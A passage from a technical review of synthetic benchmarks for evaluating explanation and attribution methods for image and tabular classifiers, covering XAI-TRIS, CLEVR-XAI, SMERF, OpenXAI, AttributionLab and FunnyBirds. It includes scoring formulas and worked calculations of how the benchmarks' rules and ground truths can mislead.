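- **Multiplicative.** The shapes and places are the same, but $x = (1 - \alpha R(H(a)))\,G(\eta)$. On a noise background the shape changes how strongly the pixels fluctuate and leaves their average at zero, so a linear classifier has nothing to work with.
- **Moved and rotated.** A T or an L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees, with blocks 4 pixels wide instead of 8.
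- **XOR.** Both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

With three backgrounds, this makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. The models are a linear classifier (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a small convolutional network. For each dataset, Clark and colleagues tried 20 values of $\alpha$ and looked for one at which the models averaged at least 80% accuracy.

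Because the signal is weak, a model's accuracy can show whether it uses both shapes. In the linear task with white noise, $\alpha$ is 0.03, so the energy of one shape is $4096 \times (0.03/0.97)^2 \approx 3.9$ times the noise variance of a single pixel. The average images of the two classes differ by both shapes, which puts them $\sqrt{2 \times 3.9} \approx 2.8$ noise standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier puts its threshold halfway between them and gets about 92% of the images right. A classifier that used only the pixels at the T's position would get about 84%. The trained models averaged between 87.9% and 90.1%, so they must use both shapes.

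This reasoning fails when accuracy reaches 100%, as it does for the convolutional network on moved shapes in white noise. That network might recognize a T from the junction alone.

With the smoothed background, the linear task uses an $\alpha$ of only 0.02. A shape fills a sixteenth of the image, so its pixels are about $4 \times 0.02/0.98 \approx 0.08$ times as strong as the background's typical fluctuation, probably too faint for a person to see. Yet the linear classifier is right nearly every time. Because the background is smooth, the classifier can use the pixels around a shape as suppressor variables, estimating roughly what the background is behind the shape and subtracting it.

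The answer key lists every pixel that belongs to a blurred shape. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both the T and the L for every image, because the absence of the L is as informative as the presence of the T. The XOR key also lists both shapes, although no pixel in them predicts the class on its own, since each is equally likely to be bright or dark in either class. Here the key is more sensible than the statistical association property, which would leave the key empty if applied strictly.

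### Scoring a heatmap, and what chance would give

Clark and colleagues take the absolute value of each attribution and score only test images that all the relevant models classified correctly. They use three rules.

Precision counts the pixels in the answer key, takes the same number of top-ranked pixels from the heatmap, and reports what share of them are in the key. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the key. The earth mover's distance treats the heatmap as a pile of earth and the key as a hole of equal volume, and finds the cheapest way of moving one into the other, where cost is mass times distance. The score is

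$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(s, F^+)}{\delta_{\max}},$$

where $\mathrm{OT}(s, F^+)$ is the lowest cost of turning heatmap $s$ into key $F^+$ and $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest distance between two pixels, $63\sqrt{2} \approx 89$.

In the linear task, two shapes of four 8-by-8 blocks cover $2 \times 4 \times 64 = 512$ of the 4,096 pixels, so a random heatmap scores 12.5% on average for both precision and mass accuracy. The generator blurs the shapes with a Gaussian of width 1.5 pixels and a cut-off of 5%, which widens the key. If the cut-off means 5% of the shape's peak, the key grows by two pixels along each straight edge, to about 850 pixels, and chance rises to about 21%. The moved-shape task has one tetromino of four 4-by-4 blocks, which covers 64 pixels, so chance is only 1.6% before blurring. Using the chance levels before blurring, a mass accuracy of 25% is sixteen times chance in the moved-shape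 task but only twice chance in the linear task.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth rule, the cosine similarity between heatmap and mask. This is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. If the mask covers a share $p$ of the image, a heatmap with the same value everywhere scores $\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.1 for an object filling 1% of the image and 0.2 for one filling 4%.

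The four rules can give very different results for the same heatmap. The table shows their results for the two fixed shapes before blurring. The earth mover's scores are rough estimates that assume the shapes' centres are 42 pixels apart.

| Heatmap | Precision | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both shapes evenly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covers the T evenly, omits the L | 0.53 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
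| Halo of 512 pixels just outside the shapes | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Under the earth mover's score, a heatmap that misses both shapes by a few pixels scores higher than one that covers the T perfectly. Even a blank heatmap scores higher than the one with the T. Clark and colleagues designed precision and the earth mover's score to give little weight to omissions, since a model may use only part of the key, but the earth mover's score does this only when the omitted part is close to something the heatmap highlights. They acknowledge that neither rule fully ignores omissions, and added mass accuracy for this reason. Mass accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a single bright pixel inside a shape gets a perfect score.

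### Sixteen methods against an edge filter

The sixteen methods include the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternNet, one of the two extensions of Pattern to neural networks. Most ran with the default settings of their software libraries. Methods that needed a baseline image used one filled with zeros, which is mid-grey here because pixel values run from −1 to 1.

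Clark and colleagues also scored four heatmaps that don't use the model: random numbers, the input image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace filters, which mark places where brightness changes sharply.

The methods often scored no better than the random heatmap, and in some settings they scored worse than the edge filters. In the example heatmaps, none of the methods placed most of its attribution on the shapes, although the outline of a tetromino was often recognizable. None of the example heatmaps from LIME were sensible. Heatmaps for the fully connected network were noisier than those for the convolutional one, especially on photographic backgrounds.

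With the smoothed background, many heatmaps for the linear classifier and the fully connected network showed a halo of attribution around the shape. The halo is a false positive under the answer key, but those pixels let the classifier subtract the background, so the halo may well be correct under the model ground truth.

PatternNet and the related method PatternAttribution scored almost perfectly on the earlier linear images, but Gjølbye and colleagues report that the two methods showed weaknesses on the non-linear tasks here. This suggests that much of their earlier success depended on the signal staying in one place and on the problem being simple enough for a linear model to solve.

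The edge filters do well because brightness changes more steeply at the edges of the shapes than in the blurred background. A background blurred over 10 pixels changes from one pixel to the next by only about 7% of its typical fluctuation. If a shape is as strong as that fluctuation and its edge is blurred over 1.5 pixels, brightness at the edge changes by about 27% of the fluctuation per pixel, nearly four times as fast. A filter that responds to steep changes will outline the shape without any information about the classes. White noise changes steeply everywhere, so the same filter lights up the whole image. *Feature salience* later found that heatmaps of watermarked pet photographs also resembled the output of an edge filter.

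Newer results show that scores depend heavily on settings. Gjølbye and colleagues reran three of the tasks in 2025, leaving out the multiplicative one and the photographic backgrounds, and required 90% accuracy from the models. They ran 200 rounds of automatic tuning against the known answers for every method with adjustable settings. Their own method, PatternLocal, was clearly the best overall on XOR and on moved shapes, except on moved shapes with a smoothed background, where Sobel and Laplace equalled or beat it.

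The filters were competitive only in that one combination. Two features of the benchmark probably help explain this. The moved shapes are only 4 pixels wide, so most of their area is outline. In the linear task, the key also includes the position of the absent shape, which no edge filter could find.

LIME's heatmaps also improved markedly when it varied the image along a small number of common patterns, but they got worse when it switched square patches on and off. Part of its earlier failure therefore came from how it divided up the image.

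### Keeping the answer key from the contestants

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform meant to make such comparisons fair. Each dataset is a separate challenge. A researcher downloads the training images and an already trained model, then uploads the code of an explanation method. The platform runs the code on private test images, scores the resulting explanations by precision, mass accuracy and the earth mover's score, and posts the results on a leaderboard.

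In 2024, EXACT was a prototype tested on XAI-TRIS. There were plans to add the older linear images and brain scans with artificial lesions. Its intended host is Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt.

Supplying the model is an improvement, because otherwise two researchers who test the same method on differently trained networks may get different results for reasons unrelated to the method. Hiding the test images helps less, because the procedure for making them is public and anyone can generate thousands more, with answers, to tune a method on. Keeping the procedure secret would prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the answers are right.

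### Questions about rendered scenes

The images in *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) look more like scenes than tetrominoes on noise do. They are computer-rendered pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain floor. The task is visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about a picture, such as what the small yellow sphere is made of. The question determines which object matters, so the correct heatmap for a picture can change with the question. An edge filter produces the same heatmap for every question, so it can't do well on all of them.

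For questions about a single object, the answer key is a mask of that object, which the renderer supplies. Questions that compare or count objects need looser keys, up to a mask of every object in the scene. Explanations are scored by mass accuracy and by a rank-based measure equivalent to precision. Chance scores are low because a ball 20 pixels across, for example, covers only about 2% of a 128 by 128 pixel image.

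The network is a Relation Network, which reduces the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 cells and compares the cells in pairs, with the question as a further input. Arras and her co-authors compared ten explanation methods, and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked at or near the top, ahead of Integrated Gradients. Samek, one of the co-authors, is also one of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes an independent replication more valuable but doesn't invalidate the result.

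The result also differs from the one on the linear images with a distractor, where the same method did only moderately well. One likely reason is that the CLEVR scenes have a plain background with little correlated noise for a network to cancel, so they rarely test how a method responds to suppressors.

The object masks are an uncertain standard because they can leave out evidence the network uses. To find the small yellow sphere, the network has to rule out the large yellow sphere and the small yellow cube. Attribution on those objects may be accurate, but it counts against the method if the mask covers only the target. Shadows cause a similar problem. A cube's shadow is evidence that the object is a cube, but it falls on the floor, outside the mask.

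### When the model combines several regions

In the simplest images, the label depends on one region, and a good heatmap only has to highlight it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a framework that varies the complexity of the model's reasoning. Its synthetic images contain a few simple parts, such as a patch of text and a box. The model relies on one part in the simple settings and on several together in the complex ones, for instance when a third part determines whether the text or the box decides the label.

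Methods that coped reasonably well on average with simple reasoning did markedly worse with complex reasoning. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let $s$, $t$ and $b$ be 1 if the switch, text and box are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the model be

$$f = s\,t + (1-s)\,b.$$

With the switch on, the output is $t$, so the box has no effect. For an image with all three parts present, $f = 1$, and the gradient is 1 for the text, 0 for the box, and $t - b = 0$ for the switch. The zero for the box is correct, but the switch also gets zero, even though the text affects the output only because the switch is on.

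Integrated Gradients does worse. Its path from an empty image passes through images where the switch is only partly on, so the model mixes text and box. Averaged over the path, the text gets 0.5, the box gets 0.5, and the switch gets 0. Half of the attribution falls on a part that the model ignores for this image. The values still add up to the output of 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

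XAI-TRIS also has a task, XOR, in which the model must combine regions, but both regions matter in every image. The switch is a harder test because the regions that matter change from image to image, and an explanation method has to follow the change.

### Small shapes in a crowd

Domeniconi and colleagues built a test with busier images. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, in random colours, sizes, positions and rotations. Many of the shapes are very small, which is hard for methods that produce coarse heatmaps. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test pages are different from the training pages. All four networks, from the older VGG11 to the transformer Swin-Tiny, reached about 99% accuracy.

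Domeniconi and colleagues treat any attribution to the background as an error, because the background can't predict the class. This is more convincing than assuming that a network uses the object, but it doesn't establish which part of the object the network uses. A triangle, for example, may be recognizable from one corner. The rule can also penalize correct heatmaps for empty shapes. An empty circle differs from a filled one in its interior, which shows the background, so a network can be right to use those pixels, but a heatmap that highlights them gets a lower score.

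They used the dataset to evaluate metrics rather than to rank explanation methods. They ran ten methods on the four networks and measured each heatmap's cosine similarity to the true mask. Then they tested which of the metrics that don't need a true mask best predicted that similarity. Average Drop, a widely used metric, predicted it worst. It multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a heatmap with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets the best possible score.

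A combined metric called ADCC adds two more criteria. It penalizes highlighting too much of the image, and it checks whether the heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. A heatmap with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere still scored about as well on ADCC as real explanations did.

The best predictor was the researchers' own metric, ARCC. It replaces Average Drop with ROAD, a refined deletion test that blends removed pixels into their surroundings and compares removing the top-ranked pixels with removing the bottom-ranked ones. ROAD depends only on the ranking. When the researchers raised every value in a heatmap to the power 1/8, which flattens it without changing the ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The standard of comparison uses cosine similarity, which also responds to flattening, so it favours ARCC somewhat. On the artificial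 birds of FunnyBirds, where the standard is based on the importance of body parts, ARCC and ROAD did not differ significantly.

### Why the benchmarks rank methods differently

Part of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks define a correct explanation differently. XAI-TRIS includes the position of an absent shape, CLEVR-XAI includes the object in the question, and SMERF includes the parts that the model's reasoning depends on. A method that highlights whatever is visible and relevant would lose points on the linear tetrominoes in XAI-TRIS for omitting the absent shape, but not on the rendered scenes in CLEVR-XAI.

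A method's score also depends on how its attributions are combined into a single heatmap, which papers often mention only in passing. A colour image has three attributions per pixel, one for each channel. If they are 3, −2 and −1, adding them gives 0, adding their absolute values gives 6, and adding only the positive values gives 3. Depending on the rule, the same pixel can appear irrelevant or among the most important in the image.

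The signs of attributions matter in grey images too. In the blood-marker example, marginal Shapley values gave the marker 3 and the suppressor −1. If the key contains only the marker, the mass accuracy is 75% with absolute values, which XAI-TRIS uses, and 100% with positive values only, because the suppressor's −1 is dropped. Two benchmarks that differ only in how they treat negative values could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether SHAP has a problem with suppressors.

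Squaring the attributions, another common option, raises mass accuracy for any heatmap that is brighter inside the key than outside. Suppose the key covers 12.5% of an image, and a method assigns an attribution of 2 to each pixel inside it and 1 to each pixel outside. Mass accuracy is then 22%. Squaring raises it to 36% but doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, so precision stays the same.

The network under test also affects the scores. Grad-CAM takes its heatmap from a layer inside the network, so the heatmap's resolution depends on that layer. In the Relation Network's 8-by-8 grid, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the heatmap is bound to spill over the edges of a small object. On a standard 224-by-224 photograph, a late layer may have 7 by 7 cells and an early one 56 by 56. Domeniconi and colleagues took their class activation maps, a family that includes Grad-CAM, from the end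 of the earliest stage of each network. This gives the maps a fair chance of locating small shapes, but most people use the last layer, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

The effect of a network's accuracy on its explanations can easily be mistaken for an effect of its architecture. Arras and her co-authors found that the quality of explanations varies with how well the network performs. On moved tetrominoes in white noise, the convolutional network averaged 100% accuracy and the fully connected one 88.9%. The fully connected network's heatmaps may be noisier because explanation methods have trouble with such networks, or because this one had learned the shapes less well.

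The largest difference in a method's scores between architectures came on ImageNet photographs, where Domeniconi and colleagues had no known correct explanations and relied on ARCC. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, scored 0.54 on VGG11, the highest of the ten methods in their standard form, but 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, the lowest of the ten. The scores varied widely from image to image, and ARCC is only a proxy for the truth, but a reversal this large makes it risky to recommend a method based on results from one network.

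## Does the trained network use the features that the tester planted?

A network can reach 100% accuracy in a way that the tester didn't intend. If one class of images contains a square and the other a circle, a network can separate them by the whole outline, by the straight edges or by a single corner. Many models can predict equally well from different information, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. If the network uses only the corner, a correct heatmap highlights only the corner and scores badly against a mask of the whole square.

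Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer raised this problem in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, for networks that process graphs, such as molecules represented as linked atoms. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, summarize the argument with four features. The label depends on A and B, but C closely tracks A and D closely tracks B. A network may therefore rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D is then correct, but the test counts it as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues add that the risk grows as the label rule becomes more complex.

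In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that did not use all the planted features. It learned to classify two images correctly. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The researchers then tested the network on the central objects alone and on the edge objects alone. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the edge objects but dropped to 50%, the level of guessing, on the central ones.

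Those two images were the whole training set, so nothing in training required the network to learn both objects. The experiment shows that the gap can occur, but not how often it occurs in a benchmark with thousands of images. In the linear tetromino task, for example, the models were too accurate to have used only one of the shapes.

*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much changing the network can change an explanation method's score. The researchers compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays with regions that radiologists had outlined. They then fine-tuned two copies of the network, adding a penalty that pulled one copy's heatmaps into the outlines and pushed the other's out.

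For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the original network's heatmaps hit the outlined region in 11% of cases, compared with 58% for the first copy and 3% for the second. Yet the three networks detected the disease about equally well, with an AUC (the probability that a diseased case gets a higher score than a healthy one) of 0.83 or 0.84. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, both copies had an AUC of 0.87, but the hit rate was 93% for the first and 0% for the second.

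The outlines mark what radiologists look at in real images, so they aren't planted features. The fine-tuning also acted directly on the heatmaps, so the networks may have switched to different evidence or kept the old evidence and changed only how Grad-CAM displays it. In either case, a benchmark that used just one of these networks would have given Grad-CAM a high or low score depending mostly on which network it used. The effect varied by method. In further experiments, the gap between the two copies reached 0.243 on a precision score for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy versions of the input, but never exceeded 0.013 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

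### Data that leave one good answer

One remedy is to design the data so that a network can't be accurate without the planted features. Agarwal and colleagues built a generator of synthetic tables for this purpose. By default, it makes 20 features and sorts the rows into 10 clusters, each with its own label rule. For cluster $k$, the generator draws a mask $m_k$ of zeros and ones, giving each feature a one-in-four chance of counting, and weights $w_k$ between −1 and 1. The label then depends on

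$$\sum_j m_{k,j}\,w_{k,j}\,x_j.$$

On average, five features matter in each cluster, and the mask is the answer key for every row in it.

A theorem guarantees that the most accurate model follows the answer key if three conditions hold. The features are independent, so the model can't use C in place of A. Rows in different clusters are much farther apart than rows in the same cluster, so it is clear which rule applies. And each cluster has a single set of relevant features with a clear order of importance. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model ranked the features differently from the key in some cluster, one could build a more accurate model that ranked them correctly.

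The theorem covers only the most accurate model, although the paper's main text extends the claim to any accurate model. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the neural network supplied with the dataset, which gets 90.32% of test cases right.

The proof also has a gap, because accuracy depends only on the model's decisions, while explanation methods usually explain its scores. Suppose the label is positive whenever $x_1 > 0$. Models with the scores $x_1$ and $x_1(2 + \sin x_2)$ make the same decisions, since the factor in brackets is always positive, so both are perfectly accurate. But at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the gradient of the second model is 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. The gradient correctly ranks $x_2$ first for this model, even though $x_2$ is irrelevant to the label. Training is unlikely to produce this exact formula, but the three conditions don't rule out a similar one.

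The clusters can also make a network depend on features that the mask excludes. The generator centres cluster $k$ at 6 on the $k$-th feature and at 0 on the others, so a network needs that feature to know which label rule to apply. The feature works like the switch in the earlier example with text and a box. A method that compares the row with an all-zero baseline may give the feature credit, because changing it from 6 to 0 takes the row out of its cluster. If the mask excludes the feature, the answer key would count this credit as an error.

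Using independent features also makes the test easier than one on real data. It removes the correlations that distort SHAP and the suppressor variables that researchers disagree about, so a good score here is no evidence that a method can handle either.

Agarwal and colleagues present their generator as a correction to XAI-Bench, a library by Liu and colleagues. They say the models in XAI-Bench may not follow the ground truth. This objection applies less to the library's ground-truth Shapley values, because Liu and colleagues compute them from the trained model's output. If the model had switched from features A and B to C and D, those values would have changed too.

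### Models that anyone can read

A tester can avoid the problem by explaining a model simple enough to read, as Riccardo Guidotti did in 2021 with classifiers made of explicit rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that such classifiers suit only explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs, because the other methods need a trained network.

Agarwal and colleagues use logistic regression, which has gradients, and treat its coefficients as the correct explanation. The data can be real because the correct explanation comes from the model. On a table of home-equity loan applications, they measured the rank correlation between each method's attributions and the coefficients. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored 1.000, LIME scored 0.946, and random attributions scored 0.002. SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input both scored only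 0.291.

The perfect scores follow from the formula. If the model's output is the probability $p$ and $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,w_j.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order as their coefficients. SHAP measures how much a feature's value contributes relative to a baseline. For the log-odds of this model, that contribution is $w_j$ times the difference between $x_j$ and its baseline, so a feature with a large coefficient gets a SHAP value of zero if its value equals the baseline. SHAP scores low because it defines importance differently, so the low score doesn't mean that it misdescribes the model.

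Integrated Gradients would have scored lower in its usual form. The researchers turned off its last step, which multiplies the result by the change in the input. With that step and an all-zero baseline, the method would have ranked the features exactly as gradient times input does, and scored 0.291.

### Setting the weights by hand

Simple models don't resemble the networks that people want to explain. Zhang and colleagues therefore build a convolutional network and choose every weight themselves instead of training it, so they know what it computes.

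Their main network reports which colour covers the most pixels in an image. It begins with a circuit that recognizes one whole number. The basic part is the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers,

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Combining two of these gives

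$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr),$$

which is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. To recognize the number 5, the circuit checks whether $x$ is greater than 4 and whether it is greater than 5. For $x=4$ both answers are 0, for $x=6$ both are 1, and in each case the difference is 0. For $x=5$ the answers are 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

A colour is three whole numbers, for red, green and blue. The colour detector adds the outputs of three number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if all three match. Further convolutional layers add up the matching pixels. Their weights can be irregular, as in a trained network, provided that the weights of the paths from each pixel to the total sum to 1. The totals are the network's raw class scores, or logits.

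Each test image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background with the value (20, 20, 20). In the key, every pixel of the winning colour gets +1 because it counts towards the answer. Pixels of the other three colours get −1 because more of them would lower the winner's probability, and the background gets 0. These scores don't depend on any guess about what the network has learned.

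Zhang and colleagues also built a network that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small standard network.

### Results in the hand-built networks

The main score is the harmonic mean of mass accuracy, which the researchers call precision, and recall, the average strength of the attribution on the right pixels after scaling the largest value to 1. A method passes with a score of at least 0.5. A heatmap with perfect precision still fails if its average strength on the right pixels is a quarter of the maximum, because $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$.

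DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the researchers ignored the signs and failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately. This is a serious fault for a method designed to show whether each feature counts for or against a class.

LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. It failed with Felzenszwalb, a standard program. With Quickshift, another standard program, it passed the lower threshold but not the stricter one of 0.6. It passed both thresholds with SAM, a modern segmentation network.

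Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), although the two are hard to tell apart by eye. It failed with black because the researchers had added extra channels to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. These channels switch on for any colour that is neither a target nor the background, including black, and feed into the count through random connections. Occlusion, which covers small squares of the image and records the change in output, also passed only with the right background colour. In the white-pixel network, where the true background is black, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all did almost perfectly.

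Grad-CAM passed when the researchers scored it only on pixels that support the winning colour and blurred the answer key to match its coarse heatmaps. Two other methods that produce smooth heatmaps passed under the same conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked eight explanation methods by each test, using black as the fill-in, and compared the rankings with the one from the answer key. With the extra channels on, the rank correlation was 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, so the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. Without the channels, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.42. Unfamiliar inputs therefore explain part of the disagreement, but much of it remains even when the network does not respond to them.

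The correlations were far higher in the white-pixel network, at 0.98 and 0.94. But the researchers had to adapt the two tests for this network, because a remainder can stay the same when many pixels change. The adapted tests in effect count how many white pixels a method ranks highly. The key also contains white pixels, so the high agreement is weak evidence about the usual tests.

### Why a failure is worth more than a pass

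Most explanation methods claim to work on a broad class of models. Zhang and colleagues write this claim as

$$M(\mathcal{A}(f,D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the explanation method, $D$ the data, $M$ the measure of faithfulness, $\gamma$ the threshold and $\mathcal{F}$ the class of models. A single network below the threshold disproves the claim, and nobody can dispute the result by saying that the network may have used other features. A pass adds one network to the list of those on which the method works, out of a practically unlimited number.

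A method that fails this test may still work on a user's own network. The colour detector responds to a green value of 127 but not to 126 or 128, which is far more abrupt than one would expect from a network trained on photographs. Failures are most informative when their cause is known and also present in ordinary use. A wrong baseline is one such cause, because users of real networks have to choose a baseline without knowing the right one. When the researchers applied Integrated Gradients to a network trained on ImageNet, changing the baseline changed which objects the heatmap highlighted.

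The networks here also have only convolutional and fully connected layers, so the results don't cover transformers, whose attention layers combine information from across the image differently.

### Measuring importance by taking parts away

With a trained network, the tester can give up on knowing the answer in advance and measure it. The importance of part $j$ of an input is the change in the output when the part disappears:

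$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j).$$

This gives ground truth about the model even if the network ignores half of the planted features or classifies badly. It requires removing features cleanly, and *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses artificial birds designed to allow that.

Each bird has five removable parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues counts the body as a sixth part, but in the original dataset the body is never removed. The five parts make 2,592 combinations, from which the researchers drew 50 classes at random. There are 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

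Some training images show birds with missing parts, which may fit several classes. Every class that has all the remaining parts then counts as correct, with equal probability.

To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into a score per part, for instance by adding up the attribution on the wings, and into a list of the parts that it treats as important. They then assess three properties:

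- **Correctness.** The test removes each part in turn and records how much the logit of the bird's class drops. It then calculates the rank correlation between these drops and the explanation's scores, rescaled so that a random order averages 0.5.
- **Completeness.** Keeping only the parts on the list should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The list should also cover a set of parts that is enough to identify the class. A penalty for listing parts that don't matter stops a method from simply listing everything.
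- **Contrastivity.** The test picks two other classes that each share two parts with the bird, with no part in common between the pairs. An explanation for each class should highlight that class's parts.

Two further checks guard against networks that are easy to explain for bad reasons. They measure the network's accuracy and the share of background objects that can be removed without lowering the logit by 5% or more.

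Across 24 combinations of network and method, BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, had the highest average score. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation made for transformers came second. Of the methods that work on any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME was about as complete, but its scores were a poor guide to how much each part mattered. The ranking of the methods varied between networks, and scores were consistently better on the older VGG16 than on ResNet-50.

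Every method was weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods find the right areas but can't rank them reliably, or that a heatmap is too simple a summary of what the network does.

A third explanation is that the ranking itself may be unstable, because the classes cover so few of the possible combinations. If a bird's tail is removed, 8 other combinations share its beak, eyes, feet and wings. The chance that none of the other 49 classes uses one of them is about 86%. For the eyes, which have only 2 alternatives, it is about 96%. The remaining four parts therefore usually still identify the class with certainty, and training on the labels pushes the network to keep its prediction confident. The drop in the logit then measures how much spare evidence the network has. This drop may differ only slightly between two parts, but a rank correlation gives a tiny difference the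 same weight as a large one.

By the same arithmetic, the tail and wings alone identify about two birds in five. A network could ignore the other three parts for those birds and still be right, so a tester who assumed that it uses all five would often judge explanations against the wrong set of parts. Testing by removal doesn't require this assumption.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach in September 2026. They turned the birds into white silhouettes, which made a few classes identical and left 47 distinct classes. They then traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the centre as a time series of up to 1,251 steps. To remove a part from a series, they removed it from the image and traced the new outline.

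For tables, they used the three-number example described earlier, with each number restricted to steps of 0.01. The intervention lowers one number by one step, which keeps the changed row within the range of the training data and avoids the need for a baseline.

They scored nine methods with a similarity measure that treats the attribution and the truth as distributions and adds up their overlap. A score of 1 is perfect. Dashes mark combinations they didn't run.

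| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLift | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |

LORE explains a prediction through rules that hold near the input. RISE applies hundreds of random masks to the input and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output. T-SHAP adapts SHAP to stretches of a time series. KernelSHAP, the usual sampling version of SHAP, treated every time step as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this as one reason for KernelSHAP's near-zero score.

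For the three methods at the top of the silhouette column, scores vary widely between images, with an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is possible only if many images score close to 0 and many others close to 1, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little. A second measure, which checks whether a heatmap separates relevant from irrelevant locations, reversed the order. LIME scored 0.932 and the plain gradient scored 0.500, which is chance. LIME's patches followed the outline of the bird, so it kept its attribution off the background but divided it badly among the parts.

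Parts also cannot be removed cleanly from the silhouettes, as they can from the coloured images, because the intervention sets the part's pixels to black. Removing an eye leaves a hole in the head, whereas a bird drawn without eyes would have a solid silhouette. If the network has never seen such holes, some of the measured importance comes from its reaction to an unfamiliar image.

The classifiers had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98 on tables, 0.89 on silhouettes and 0.63 on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this uneven performance doesn't invalidate the tests, because the intervention measures what the model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. They are right about the answer key, but a method's score on a poor classifier may not carry over to a good one.

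### When the answer key and the method share a formula

Some explanation methods also use the equation for $g_j$. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use it both to describe methods that perturb the input and to define the truth that those methods have to match. An occlusion method that could use the renderer to remove whole parts would get a perfect score by definition.

The methods don't have the renderer or the list of parts. They cover patches with a fixed colour, so the coloured birds test how well a crude removal approximates a clean one. That test is useful, but it favours methods based on removal over methods that define importance differently. On the silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP replace patches with black, just as the answer key does, so they differ from the key mainly in how they divide up the bird and combine the results of many removals.

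The overlap is clearest in the tables. For a small step, the drop in output is close to the slope times the size of the step:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

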